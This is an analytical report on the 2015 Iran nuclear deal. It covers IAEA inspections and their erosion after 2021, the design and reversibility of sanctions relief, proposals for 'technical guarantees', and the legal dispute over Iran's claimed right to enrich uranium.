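The deal's procedure for undeclared sites became known for its 24-day limit. The procedure applied anywhere in Iran, including military bases. For example, it would have covered a military workshop if satellite images led the IAEA to suspect that the workshop was making centrifuge parts.

The IAEA would first tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for an explanation. This stage had no deadline. If the answer did not settle the matter, the IAEA could request access in writing, giving its reasons and making relevant information available. The two sides then had 14 days from the request to agree on a visit or on another way to answer the question. Iran could, for instance, offer access to part of the site.

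If they failed, the Joint Commission had another seven days, until 22 March, to advise on what Iran must do. It could decide by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran then had three days, until 25 March, to comply.

The voting rule mattered as much as the deadlines. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had five votes, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western parties had only four votes and would have needed Russia or China to vote with them.

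Iran also obtained protections. The IAEA could ask to visit a site only to resolve concerns about whether Iran was meeting its nuclear obligations. It had to keep these requests to the minimum necessary, and could not use them to interfere with military or other national security activities. It also had to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". The Joint Commission's work was confidential.

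Critics said that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. The wait could be even longer, because the 24 days did not include the time Iran spent explaining itself. But the IAEA could still request access at 24 hours' notice under the Additional Protocol, which the procedure did not replace. Defenders also pointed out that uranium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to remove. This answers the criticism well for sites where Iran had handled uranium, but poorly for an office where engineers had modelled explosions on a computer.

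A short deadline did not guarantee a quick visit either. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol, and Iran refused until late August. If a government refuses, inspectors can only report the refusal and leave other governments to respond.

### The IAEA's findings from 2016 to 2019

The IAEA reported every quarter on what it had measured, but left each government to judge whether Iran was complying. Both the Obama and Trump administrations certified that it was. By mid-2019, the agency had told the Security Council 15 times that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments (United Nations, 2019).

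The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2019) shows how closely inspectors could follow the programme. Iran was using no more than 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium at Natanz, and was not enriching it above 3.67%. Its enriched stock contained 174.1 kilograms of uranium, below the limit of 202.8. Inspectors recorded that Iran had taken 52 centrifuges from storage to replace broken ones, and traced two rotors from Natanz to a workshop for testing. They had also visited every site they needed to see under the Additional Protocol.

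One technical matter was still open. Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6 centrifuges and tested up to ten of them with uranium, although it was not due to begin tests of up to 30 until 2024. The IAEA said only that discussions about these machines were continuing.

The clearest lapses concerned heavy water. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the first report after the deal took effect, put Iran's stock at 130.9 tonnes on 17 February, just above the 130 tonnes the deal allowed. A week later, Iran had shipped 20 tonnes abroad. A US official quoted by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, said Iran had "made no effort to hide anything" from the IAEA.

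Iran's stock of heavy water exceeded the 130-tonne limit again in autumn 2016. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring* report of November 2016 records 130.0 tonnes on 25 October and 130.1 tonnes on 8 November, six days after the director general, Yukiya Amano, raised the matter with Iran's nuclear chief. Iran then shipped out 11 tonnes, which inspectors measured at their destination on 6 December, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring* report of December 2016. In footage published by the United Nations, Amano said such situations should be avoided to maintain international confidence.

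Iran exceeded the limit only slightly, and whether this broke the deal is arguable. The deal estimated Iran's heavy water needs at 130 tonnes and required it to offer the rest for export, which is why Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, called the figure a "soft limit". But the Institute for Science and International Security objected, in its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report*, that Iran kept producing for two weeks after reaching the cap, when it could have poured the excess into a river. Its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* also counted 11 tonnes held abroad, which brought Iran's total to 135.2 tonnes.

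Inspectors verified and sealed the first shipment of heavy water, 20 tonnes, before it left Iran. In *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think-tank that opposed the deal, pointed to a footnote saying that the agency had yet to verify the quantity shipped, but only the check on arrival was outstanding.

The excess heavy water did not bring Iran closer to a bomb, since heavy water is not an explosive material and Iran had already disabled its only heavy-water reactor. The lapses show that inspectors could detect an excess of less than 0.1 per cent, and that Iran was willing to test a limit even after a warning.

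Critics found it hard to check the IAEA's findings because the reports were so brief. The Institute for Science and International Security complained that "key information is still lacking". When the agency published more figures in February 2017, an Iranian official objected to including confidential information "under the pretext of transparency", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran*. The dispute arose because inspectors need countries to trust them to keep secrets, while outsiders want enough detail to judge for themselves.

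### Military sites and past weapons work

More seriously, critics doubted that inspectors were visiting military sites, where Iran would be most likely to design a weapon. The deal banned computer models of nuclear explosions and several kinds of explosives research, but gave the IAEA no routine way to look for such work. The IAEA reported on these bans in a single sentence, which said that verification of these and several other commitments "continues". Defenders replied that inspectors could go to a military site whenever they had evidence, and that visits without evidence would be fishing expeditions. That is reasonable, but it means that verifying the ban on weapons research depended largely on tips from intelligence agencies.

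Inspectors also needed to know about Iran's earlier weapons work, because it would give them a better idea of what to look for. The deal required Iran to complete an agreed set of steps with the IAEA by October 2015. In December the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, and its board then closed the matter, even though Iran had never admitted to the effort. The six powers gave up a full account of that work in order to get limits on Iran's future nuclear activities. In the deal itself, they had promised to put forward a resolution "with a view to closing the issue", which all but settled the outcome in advance.

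In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of documents about Iran's nuclear weapons effort. Benjamin Netanyahu presented it that April as proof that Iran had lied and was keeping its knowledge for later use. Supporters of the deal answered that most of the files dated from before 2004 and described a programme that the IAEA and US intelligence already knew about. Both points are fair. The archive showed that Iran had withheld records from the investigation the IAEA's board had closed, but it didn't show that Iran was breaking the deal's limits.

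Inspectors also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) names three, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and links them to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. By the time of the report, Iran had still not given technically credible explanations for the traces.

These traces confirm that Iran's declarations were incomplete, so the IAEA was right to withhold its broader conclusion. They also support the defenders' claim that uranium particles can reveal a site many years later. Between 2016 and mid-2019, the agency reported no secret enrichment plant.

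### What inspectors lost from 2021

After the US left the deal, Iran abandoned the limits first and the inspections only later. It cut back its commitments in steps from May 2019, but inspectors stayed and measured each breach, so other governments knew how far Iran had gone. In November 2019, for example, Iran told the IAEA that its heavy water had passed 130 tonnes, and inspectors found 131.5 tonnes (IAEA 2019).

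Under a new law, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring* report of May 2021 describes a temporary understanding that kept some cameras running, though Iran held the recordings. In June 2022, Iran removed all the equipment the IAEA had installed for the deal.

Inspectors could still visit declared plants under ordinary safeguards. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring* report of May 2025 lists when they had last checked each part of the programme:

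| Part of the programme | Last check |
|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow | Late May 2025 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | May 2025, partly from Iran's estimates |
| On-line enrichment monitors | June 2022 |
| Manufacture of centrifuges, rotors and bellows | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Sites covered by the Additional Protocol | February 2021 |

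Iran still had 124 designated inspectors on its list in May 2025, almost as many as the deal had called for. They had lost the right to see most of what was outside the enrichment plants. They could still check a good deal inside the plants, and had verified all the uranium enriched to 60% that Fordow had produced since November 2022.

The worst gap was in the record of centrifuges. To know how many a country has, inspectors start from a complete count, add every machine it makes and subtract every one it destroys. From February 2021, they could count the centrifuges Iran installed but not those it made. The IAEA concluded that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

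Inspectors can reconstruct records of uranium more easily than records of centrifuges, because the feed, product and waste of an enrichment plant have to balance. An unused centrifuge rotor leaves no waste, emits no radiation and can be stored in any warehouse. If Iran invited inspectors back and showed them 15,000 centrifuges, they could confirm that it had at least that many, but could not measure how many it had kept back. They could examine production logs, carbon fibre purchases and the wear on machine tools, but most of that evidence would come from Iran. A count of AI chips would have the same weakness if the counting lapsed.

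A small error in the count of centrifuges could hide enough machines to enrich uranium for a weapon. By May 2025 Iran had installed 75 cascades of newer centrifuges, or about 13,000 machines, in the main plant at Natanz and at Fordow. It could have accumulated the 1,030 IR-6s in the earlier example by setting aside about 20 a month in the four years and three months after monitoring ended. Iran would need far fewer if it started with its 60% enriched uranium. A single hidden cascade of 175 IR-6s could enrich the entire May 2025 stock to weapons grade in seven and a half months.

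### After the attacks of June 2025

The agency stopped its inspections when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. That September, it found that it had also lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's stocks of low and highly enriched uranium (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). The bombing made the centrifuge record harder to reconstruct, because nobody outside Iran could count the destroyed machines.

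By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to all the undamaged sites except an unbuilt power station with no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran had not let them into any of the bombed sites. They also did not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was, which Iran had declared the day before the Israeli attack. Iran argued that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replied that Iran could not make its safeguards duties conditional on the removal of threats.

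The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) puts that stock at 440 kilograms, most of it believed to be underground at Isfahan. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant there (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026) and urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

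## Sanctions relief as the price of the limits

Inspectors could check Iran's side of the deal by weighing and counting, but the sanctions relief it received in return was harder to measure because the other parties handed over very little directly. They mostly gave foreign companies permission to trade with Iran, and the value of that permission depended on how many companies used it and how long they expected it to last.

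### Monthly payments under the interim deal

The interim accord of November 2013 most resembled an ordinary payment. It had a six-month term, renewable only if both sides agreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*. In return for freezing most of its programme, Iran could bring home $700 million a month of its own oil earnings. The United States allowed another $65 million a month for Iranian students' tuition, paid directly to their universities abroad.

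At that rate Iran could repatriate $8.4 billion a year, roughly a quarter of its 2013 oil earnings. Over the accord's two years, this came to about $17 billion. Much of the rest of its oil income stayed in foreign banks, so the United States still had most of its leverage when the final talks began.

Monthly payments limited what either side could lose. The United States could have withheld the next instalment if Iran had resumed enrichment to 20%, and Iran could have restarted its centrifuges if the instalments had stopped. Nephew (2026), in *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA*, adds that the narrow terms prevented quarrels. Iran had accepted that the United States effectively had a veto over who received money through the accord's humanitarian channel, so both governments treated later delays as technical problems.

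He contrasts this with the memorandum of June 2026, which promised to make Iran's restricted funds "fully usable for payment to any ultimate beneficiary" that Iran named. US officials then said publicly that they would control the spending. Iran denied this, and apparently received none of the money in the following weeks.

Monthly payments suited a freeze because Iran also maintained the freeze month by month. Removing a reactor core is a single large step, and Iran wanted large sanctions relief in exchange.

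### Iran performed first

The 2015 deal's implementation plan, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015), set the order of steps. The deal came into effect on 18 October 2015, known as Adoption Day. From then on, the United States was to issue its waivers and the EU was to adopt a regulation ending its economic sanctions, but neither would take effect until the IAEA reported that Iran had completed its required steps. This works like escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until delivery.

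Iran cut back its centrifuges and uranium and disabled the Arak reactor within 90 days. Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA certified this work.

The arrangement protected Iran well during those 90 days, since the other governments had promised to act on the IAEA's report. It protected Iran much less afterwards, because Iran had made its largest concessions at the start, while the United States had to keep permitting trade with Iran for years.

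The plan also left the most durable relief until later. In October 2023, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, the EU would end its remaining nuclear sanctions and the US administration would ask Congress to repeal the American ones. Iran would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol at the same time. In October 2025 the Security Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

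### Waived, suspended or terminated

The UN, the EU and the United States each gave relief in a different legal form. The Security Council terminated its earlier resolutions, but a complaint could bring them back through the snapback procedure. The EU terminated the regulation that bound European companies but only suspended most of the underlying policy decision until 2023. The United States revoked several executive orders and took hundreds of companies and people off its sanctions lists. It promised only to "cease the application" of the sanctions that Congress had written into law.

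The president had little choice about this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026), US law generally lets a president waive the Iran sanctions if that serves the national interest or national security, but sets much harder conditions for ending them. Under a 2010 law, for example, the president must certify that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has verifiably dismantled its ballistic missiles and any nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The deal covered neither terrorism nor missiles, so Iran could have complied fully and still not met these conditions. Without that certification, only Congress could make the relief permanent, and the deal could not oblige it to.

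The administration therefore had to keep renewing four main waivers. The Congressional Research Service gives their terms as they stood after the last renewal, on 12 January 2018:

| Law | Main business affected | Length of waiver | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for 2012 | Foreign banks in countries that kept buying Iranian oil | 120 days | 12 May 2018 |
| Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act | Energy, shipping, ports and metals | 180 days | 11 July 2018 |
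| Iran Sanctions Act | Investment in oil and gas | Six months | 12 July 2018 |
| Iran Threat Reduction Act | Insurance for the oil trade; Iranian government debt | Six months | 12 July 2018 |

A president had to renew the sanctions waivers every few months to keep the deal, and could leave it by letting them expire.

Many US sanctions stayed in force under the deal. The relief applied to foreigners, so Americans still could not trade with Iran or invest there, with a few exceptions. The United States agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft, business by American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and imports of Iranian carpets and food such as pistachios and caviar. It kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles, human rights and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests. Iranian banks remained shut out of the US financial system.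 American exports to Iran fell from $281 million in 2015 to $137 million in 2017.

The EU kept its embargo on arms and missile technology, and its travel bans and asset freezes on 84 Iranians over human rights or terrorism.

### What Iran had gained by early 2018

Oil recovered fastest. Iran had exported about 2.5 million barrels of crude a day in 2011 and about 1.1 million under the sanctions. The IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018) shows the recovery by Iranian fiscal year, which ends on 20 March:

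| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude exports, million barrels a day | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Oil and gas export earnings | $26.9bn | $49.8bn | $63.7bn |
| Economic growth | −1.6% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Growth outside oil | −3.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment | 11.0% | 12.4% | 11.8% |

The Congressional Research Service instead put growth at about 7% in both 2016 and 2017. Its 2016 figure may be based on older data, since the IMF was still projecting 6.6% for 2016/17 in early 2017, according to excerpts in The Iran Primer's *IMF Report on Iran's Economy* (2017).

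Oil accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in 2016/17, judging by the IMF's growth rates for oil and non-oil output. This recovery needed little new money, because Iran already had the wells and the customers. European buyers had bought about 600,000 barrels a day in 2011. They returned in March 2016 and were soon buying nearly as much as before.

Investment did not recover in the same way. Fixed investment, meaning spending on things like buildings and machinery, fell from 23.3% of the economy in 2015/16 to 20.9% the following year. Part of that fall reflects the jump in oil output, which made the economy larger. But the IMF's figures imply that investment rose only about 2.5% in rials while consumer prices rose 9%, so it probably shrank in real terms during the first year of relief.

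Iran also regained access to its foreign reserves. It had about $115 billion in banks abroad when the sanctions ended, and Iranian officials said in February 2016 that they could use the money. Iran owed about $60 billion of this, including $20 billion to China, leaving about $55 billion available. It kept most of that abroad to pay for imports and manage its cash.

President Rouhani at first treated the sanctions relief as complete. In a letter to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which The Iran Primer published as *Rouhani Letter to Khamenei on Nuclear Deal* (2016), he listed sanctions on banking, oil, shipping and aircraft among those removed, and said that the frozen assets could now be used for investment and job creation.

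Foreign companies did sign contracts. Peugeot increased its investment in Iran by $400 million, Citroën agreed to a $300 million venture, and Renault planned a factory to make 150,000 cars a year. Siemens agreed to share gas turbine technology. In energy, Iran signed several new agreements from mid-2016, and in October 2017 it reached broad deals with Russia worth up to an estimated $30 billion, although it was unclear how much of this would go ahead. Iran said it needed $130 billion to $145 billion of new investment by 2020 just to stop its oil production capacity from falling.

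Iran received few of the aircraft it contracted to buy. It ordered 120 planes from the European manufacturers Airbus and ATR and received 16. It received none from Boeing, which did not sign its contract until December 2016. These figures come from Batmanghelidj, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Using ‘technical guarantees’ to restore and sustain the Iran nuclear deal*, a paper for the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders. Aircraft were one of the few things the United States had specifically promised to license, including European planes with American parts, but Iran's airlines struggled to find financing for them.

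### Why large banks stayed away

Most other business with Iran depended on banks too. An exporter needs a bank to receive the payment, and often another to guarantee it. Fourteen months before the US withdrawal, the IMF reported that a shortage of banking links was holding back Iran's trade, foreign investment and use of its own reserves.

The Congressional Research Service gives four reasons for the banks' caution. They feared penalties under the remaining US sanctions, and they remembered earlier US fines for doing business with Iran. They distrusted Iran's controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. They also could not send Iranian payments through the US financial system, which made the business slower and more expensive.

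A bank could reasonably stay out of Iran even if it thought a penalty unlikely. Suppose it expects to earn $20 million a year there, but would face a $2 billion penalty if a client turned out to be a front for the Revolutionary Guards. A 1% chance of that each year would wipe out the expected profit. Under the deal, the United States would not punish a foreign bank merely because its Iranian partner also served people under sanctions. But the foreign bank still had to avoid any part in those dealings, so it had to find out who owned its clients, and the IMF found ownership in Iran opaque.

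The weakness of Iran's banks made the problem worse. By March 2015 their capital had fallen to 5.8% of risk-weighted assets, from 8.4% three years earlier, and state-owned banks had negative capital on average. A cautious lender would have hesitated to deal with them even without sanctions.

On 17 January 2016, the US government announced that it would pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle a dispute over weapons that Iran had bought before its 1979 revolution. Its own rules barred it from sending dollars directly to Iranian banks, so it paid in foreign currency through the Dutch and Swiss central banks. A commercial bank could not easily make such arrangements for every shipment of machine parts.

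Obama administration officials met European bankers to reassure them, and in October 2016 the Treasury clarified that foreign banks could pay Iran from dollars they already held. Earlier that year, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew had suggested licensing foreign clearing houses to supply dollars for trade with Iran, but the administration never issued the licenses. State export credit agencies in France, Italy, Germany and Denmark prepared to finance trade, but banks refused to join their schemes even before the United States left the deal.

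Short waivers especially discouraged long-term business. Iran's new oil contracts gave foreign companies rights for 20 to 25 years, while the waiver that protected banks handling Iranian oil payments lasted 120 days.

### Whether Washington delivered what it owed

Iran argued that the United States owed it the benefits of sanctions relief as well as legal permission to trade, and the deal's text partly supported this argument. In paragraph 26, the United States promised its best efforts to prevent interference with Iran's "full benefit" from the lifting of sanctions. Paragraph 27 required clear public guidance on what was now legal. Paragraph 28 barred replacing the old sanctions with discriminatory new procedures and committed senior officials to supporting the deal in their public statements. In paragraph 29, the United States and the EU agreed to avoid any policy "specifically intended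 to directly and adversely affect" normal trade with Iran.

In December 2015, before the relief started, Iran objected that changes to the US visa waiver programme could violate paragraph 29. Its officials later cited paragraph 24 to argue that the United States had to remove any restriction that kept Iran from the full benefits of the deal.

The United States replied that it could lift sanctions but could not order private banks to do business with Iran. Annex II listed the sanctions the United States would stop applying, and a footnote specified that Americans would generally remain barred from trading with Iran. The deal did not promise Iran access to the US financial system. Paragraph 24 did not help Iran much either, because it let Iran challenge only other "nuclear-related" sanctions, and the older trade embargo had wider purposes.

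The United States has the stronger case for 2016. The administration applied the waivers, published guidance and tried to persuade banks to return. Batmanghelidj and colleagues argue that failing to help willing companies breached paragraph 29, but that paragraph covers only policies meant to damage trade. Iran could have relied more on paragraph 33, in which all the parties promised to agree on steps to "ensure Iran's access" to trade and finance, though this committed them only to reaching a further agreement.

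The American case was much weaker by January 2018. President Trump renewed the sanctions waivers that month but said he would not do so again unless Congress and US allies fixed what he considered the deal's flaws. The United States was still applying the relief, but the threat gave companies a good reason not to use it. Such a threat is hard to reconcile with a promise of best efforts to sustain the deal.

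The IAEA could measure Iran's uranium, but no agency was responsible for measuring the sanctions relief or determining why a bank had refused a payment. Iran could take a complaint to a working group of the parties, which had 30 working days to resolve it. If that failed, Iran could go to the Joint Commission, which decided such matters by consensus. In 2021, Khamenei demanded that Iran verify the relief "in practice" before returning to the limits.

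### How quickly each side could reverse its steps

Some of Iran's steps would have taken years to reverse. Suppose that it gave up 10,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5%, which is less than it held before the deal. That contains about 6,760 kilograms of uranium, and by the formula used for breakout time each kilogram embodies about 4.34 SWU:

6,760 × 4.34 ≈ 29,300 SWU.

The 5,060 centrifuges Iran could still use would take more than six years to redo this work. Iran received raw material in exchange, and Rouhani reported imports of more than 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate. Iran would have needed a new core vessel to return the Arak reactor to its original design.

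Other steps were easier to undo. Iran had stored most of its spare centrifuges at Natanz, so it could reinstall them. It also needed only about a ninth of those 10,000 kilograms to have enough material for a bomb. This helps explain why its breakout time fell so quickly once it began to exceed the limits in 2019. Comparing a concrete-filled reactor with a signature on a waiver therefore exaggerates a real difference between the two sides.

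The United States could reverse its relief faster. The longest waiver would expire within about six months if a president did not renew it, and a new executive order could replace the ones Obama had revoked. After withdrawing in May 2018, the United States restored the full sanctions within six months. It reversed relief under the June 2026 memorandum even faster. On 22 June the Treasury licensed sales of Iranian oil until 21 August, but it revoked the licence on 7 July, 15 days later.

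However, new sanctions could not recover reserves that Iran had already moved or oil income it had already spent. Going by the IMF's figures and its projection for 2017/18, Iran earned about $60 billion more from oil and gas over the two years after 2015/16 than if its earnings had stayed at that year's level, though higher oil prices account for some of the increase. So Iran received a substantial payment for its early steps, but it could lose the later benefits, such as new factories and oil fields, before they arrived.

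### Technical guarantees

In November 2021, as Iran and the other parties prepared to resume talks on restoring the deal, Batmanghelidj and colleagues proposed a way to make sanctions relief harder to withdraw. They thought political promises were too weak, since earlier ones had not stopped Trump from leaving the deal, and that legal promises were little better. Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty, but the court could not enforce a ruling. A president could have withdrawn from the deal even if it had been a formal treaty.

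Their alternative was a "technical guarantee", a joint project that gives both sides a reason to continue as they build it. The project should match the promise it supports. For example, new transport links might support a promise of normal trade. Both sides should help pay for the project and expect future benefits that depend on cooperation. Each stage should also be costly to reverse, with some of the cost impossible to recover.

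The proposed projects included a European trade bank for Iran with US licences, government help to finance new airliners, and investment in Iran's car industry and its port at Chabahar. A council of governments and investors would investigate problems with the relief as they arose. The model was the conversion of the Arak reactor, in which several governments had working roles. The Trump administration did not fully revoke the waivers for civil nuclear cooperation until May 2020, two years after it left the deal.

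These projects would have helped Iran get around the banks' caution. A dedicated trade bank could have handled payments that commercial banks refused, and state-backed finance might have paid for more than the 16 aircraft Iran received. Iran would probably have received more of the promised benefits in 2016 and 2017, when the US government still supported the deal or at least applied it.

They would have done much less to stop a president who wanted to leave. Boeing already stood to gain billions from its Iranian order and unsuccessfully lobbied the Trump administration to save it. Most of the other losses would have fallen on European and Asian companies, because the US embargo kept Americans from investing much in Iran. The country most likely to withdraw would therefore have had the least money at stake. Batmanghelidj and colleagues acknowledge that large American investments were not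 politically feasible.

Arak is also a doubtful model for economic projects. The United States had its own reason to let the reactor's redesign continue, since the new design would produce less plutonium. It had no comparable security interest in an Iranian car factory. Some projects could have made Iran more vulnerable. A fleet of Western airliners, for example, would have needed spare parts that the United States could refuse to license.

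In August 2026, Nephew again suggested instalments. Iran's restricted oil money would go into an escrow account and be released each month for as long as ships could pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz. A third country, perhaps Pakistan, could control the account to reassure Iran. Monthly payments would limit how much either side could lose at once, but an earlier attempt to hold Iranian money in a third country went badly for Iran. In September 2023, alongside a prisoner exchange, the United States approved the transfer of $6 billion in Iranian oil earnings from South Korea to Qatar. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, US and Qatari officials reportedly agreed to stop Iran from using the money. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that it still appeared to be in Qatari banks.

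## The right to enrich and how Tehran presented the deal

Besides sanctions relief, Iran wanted other governments to accept that it was entitled to enrich uranium. Its leaders called this a right, but they used the word for three claims. A legal right would mean that international law entitled Iran to enrich, whether or not other governments liked it. Toleration would mean only that other governments stopped trying to prevent enrichment, perhaps temporarily and with conditions. Equal status would mean that Iran faced no restrictions beyond those on Germany and Japan, which also enrich uranium but have no nuclear weapons.

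A country can have one of these without the others. The United Arab Emirates has the same rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as any other member without nuclear weapons, but it promised in 2009 not to enrich. Under the 2015 deal, the other parties tolerated Iran's enrichment immediately and promised it equal status later, but the two sides never agreed on whether Iran had a legal right to enrich.

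### The argument from Article IV

Iran bases its legal claim on Article IV of the NPT. The article provides that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of its members to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Members hold this right "without discrimination", but they must exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II. In Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.

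To get from this text to a right to enrich, Iran needs four premises:

1. NPT members have a right to produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.
2. Enriching uranium for fuel is part of producing nuclear energy.
3. Iran's enrichment is peaceful, so it conforms with Article II.
4. No later obligation has overridden the right.

Hardly anyone disputes that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may use nuclear energy, but Article IV never mentions enrichment. A country can run reactors without enriching uranium by buying fuel, as Iran does from Russia for Bushehr. Iran's best argument for a right to enrich is that Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, all members without nuclear weapons, enrich uranium, and other governments do not treat this as a breach. This is good evidence that the treaty permits enrichment.

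Iran's unreported nuclear material and its weapons effort before 2003 make it harder to show that its enrichment is peaceful. The past weapons work gives other governments good reason to ask for more proof from Iran than from Japan, but it doesn't prove that reactor fuel made under inspection in 2016 violated Article II.

The strongest objection to Iran's claimed right to enrich rests on UN Security Council resolutions. In resolution 1737 of December 2006, the Council decided that Iran "shall without further delay suspend" all enrichment-related work, including research. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller concluded in *Why Is the New Agreement Between P5+1 and Iran Not Void?*, published by Opinio Juris, that the resolutions had nullified Iran's right "at least for now".

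Readers of his post tried to defend the right to enrich. One argued that states could not have surrendered an inalienable right to the Council by signing the Charter, and that the NPT merely acknowledges an existing right. That argument goes too far, because it would mean the Council could never restrain a nuclear programme that its owner called peaceful. Tyler Cullis, who had defended Iran's position in an earlier debate, argued that the Council had exceeded its powers. Article 39 of the Charter requires it to find a threat to peace before it takes enforcement action, and it had made no explicit finding about Iran. Another commenter answered that the Council necessarily makes such a finding when it invokes its enforcement powers. The Council's usual practice supported Cullis, but the Council could have met his objection at any time by adding a sentence that stated the finding.

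Heller asked how the six powers could let Iran keep enriching to 5% under the interim accord of November 2013 when the Security Council, where five of the six hold permanent seats, had ordered it to stop. One reply was that Article 103 of the UN Charter suspends a conflicting agreement only while the conflict lasts, so the Council could resolve the conflict by approving the agreement. The Council approved the final deal in July 2015, and its earlier resolutions lapsed when sanctions relief began in January 2016. By the same reasoning, any right to enrich that Iran had under the NPT revived at that point. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025 and consider the resolutions to have been back in force since late September. Iran, Russia and China consider that step invalid, so the parties again disagree about whether Iran is under an order to stop enriching.

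The NPT seems to leave its members free to enrich for peaceful purposes under safeguards, though the UN Security Council suspended that freedom for Iran from 2006 to 2016. But this freedom is less than Iran's leaders claimed, because it doesn't oblige other governments to trade with Iran. They can accept that the treaty permits enrichment and still refuse to sell Iran centrifuge parts or buy its oil.

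### Two readings of the 2013 accord

The interim accord mentioned Iran's right to nuclear energy under the NPT and, separately, a future enrichment programme that the parties would define together. It did not say that the right included enrichment. Within hours of reaching the accord, the two sides were describing it in opposite ways.

In their first statements, collected by Slate, Iranian and US officials disagreed about whether the accord recognised a right to enrich. Iran's Fars news agency reported that it did so in two places. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that other countries now had to avoid creating "any obstacle" to the programme. President Rouhani told Iranians, "Let anyone make his own reading", but insisted that the text clearly stated the right. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told ABC News, "There is no right to enrich." He said Iran could only negotiate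 for some enrichment, by meeting conditions that proved its programme was peaceful.

In much of this quarrel, Zarif and Kerry were making different claims. Al-Monitor's *Iran nuclear deal may be start of new era in Persian Gulf* quotes Zarif telling a news conference that the accord referred "in two distinct places" to enrichment continuing under any agreement. He was correct that enrichment would be tolerated, and Kerry was correct that the accord granted no legal right to it. Zarif went too far only when he said that others must not obstruct the programme, since the accord left most sanctions in place.

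Kerry had taken a different view four years earlier, when he chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He told the *Financial Times* that the Bush administration's demand for no enrichment was "ridiculous", and that Iran had a right to nuclear power "and to enrichment in that purpose". Wendy Sherman, the lead US negotiator, nevertheless said that denying the right had always been the American position. Kerry's interview didn't set policy, but it shows that Iran's reading of the NPT was not eccentric. The Obama administration also had practical reasons to reject that reading in 2013. Recognising a general right would have made it harder to ask other countries to forgo enrichment, or to ask Iran for limits in return for permission.

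### How the 2015 text left both readings standing

The final deal also kept the right to nuclear energy separate from enrichment. Its preamble says that successful implementation will let Iran "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the NPT. Enrichment appears elsewhere, as something Iran will do within limits. Zarif could read the two passages together as recognizing a right to enrich, which Kerry could deny by reading them separately.

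The negotiators also avoided wording the limits as orders. The 2013 accord had called Iran's steps "voluntary measures", and the 2015 text used the same phrase for the steps of both sides. It described the ceilings on enrichment as voluntary commitments, consistent with a long-term plan that Iran would submit to the IAEA. An Iranian official could therefore say that the country was following its own plan. The wording did not change how inspectors counted centrifuges. But Iran's government had spent nine years rejecting the Security Council's order to stop enriching, and the wording let it accept limits without conceding that the order had been lawful.

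In another passage, the two sides set out their expectations separately, so neither had to endorse the other's. Iran "envisions" moving towards a commercial enrichment programme, while the other parties "envision" gradually gaining confidence that the programme is peaceful.

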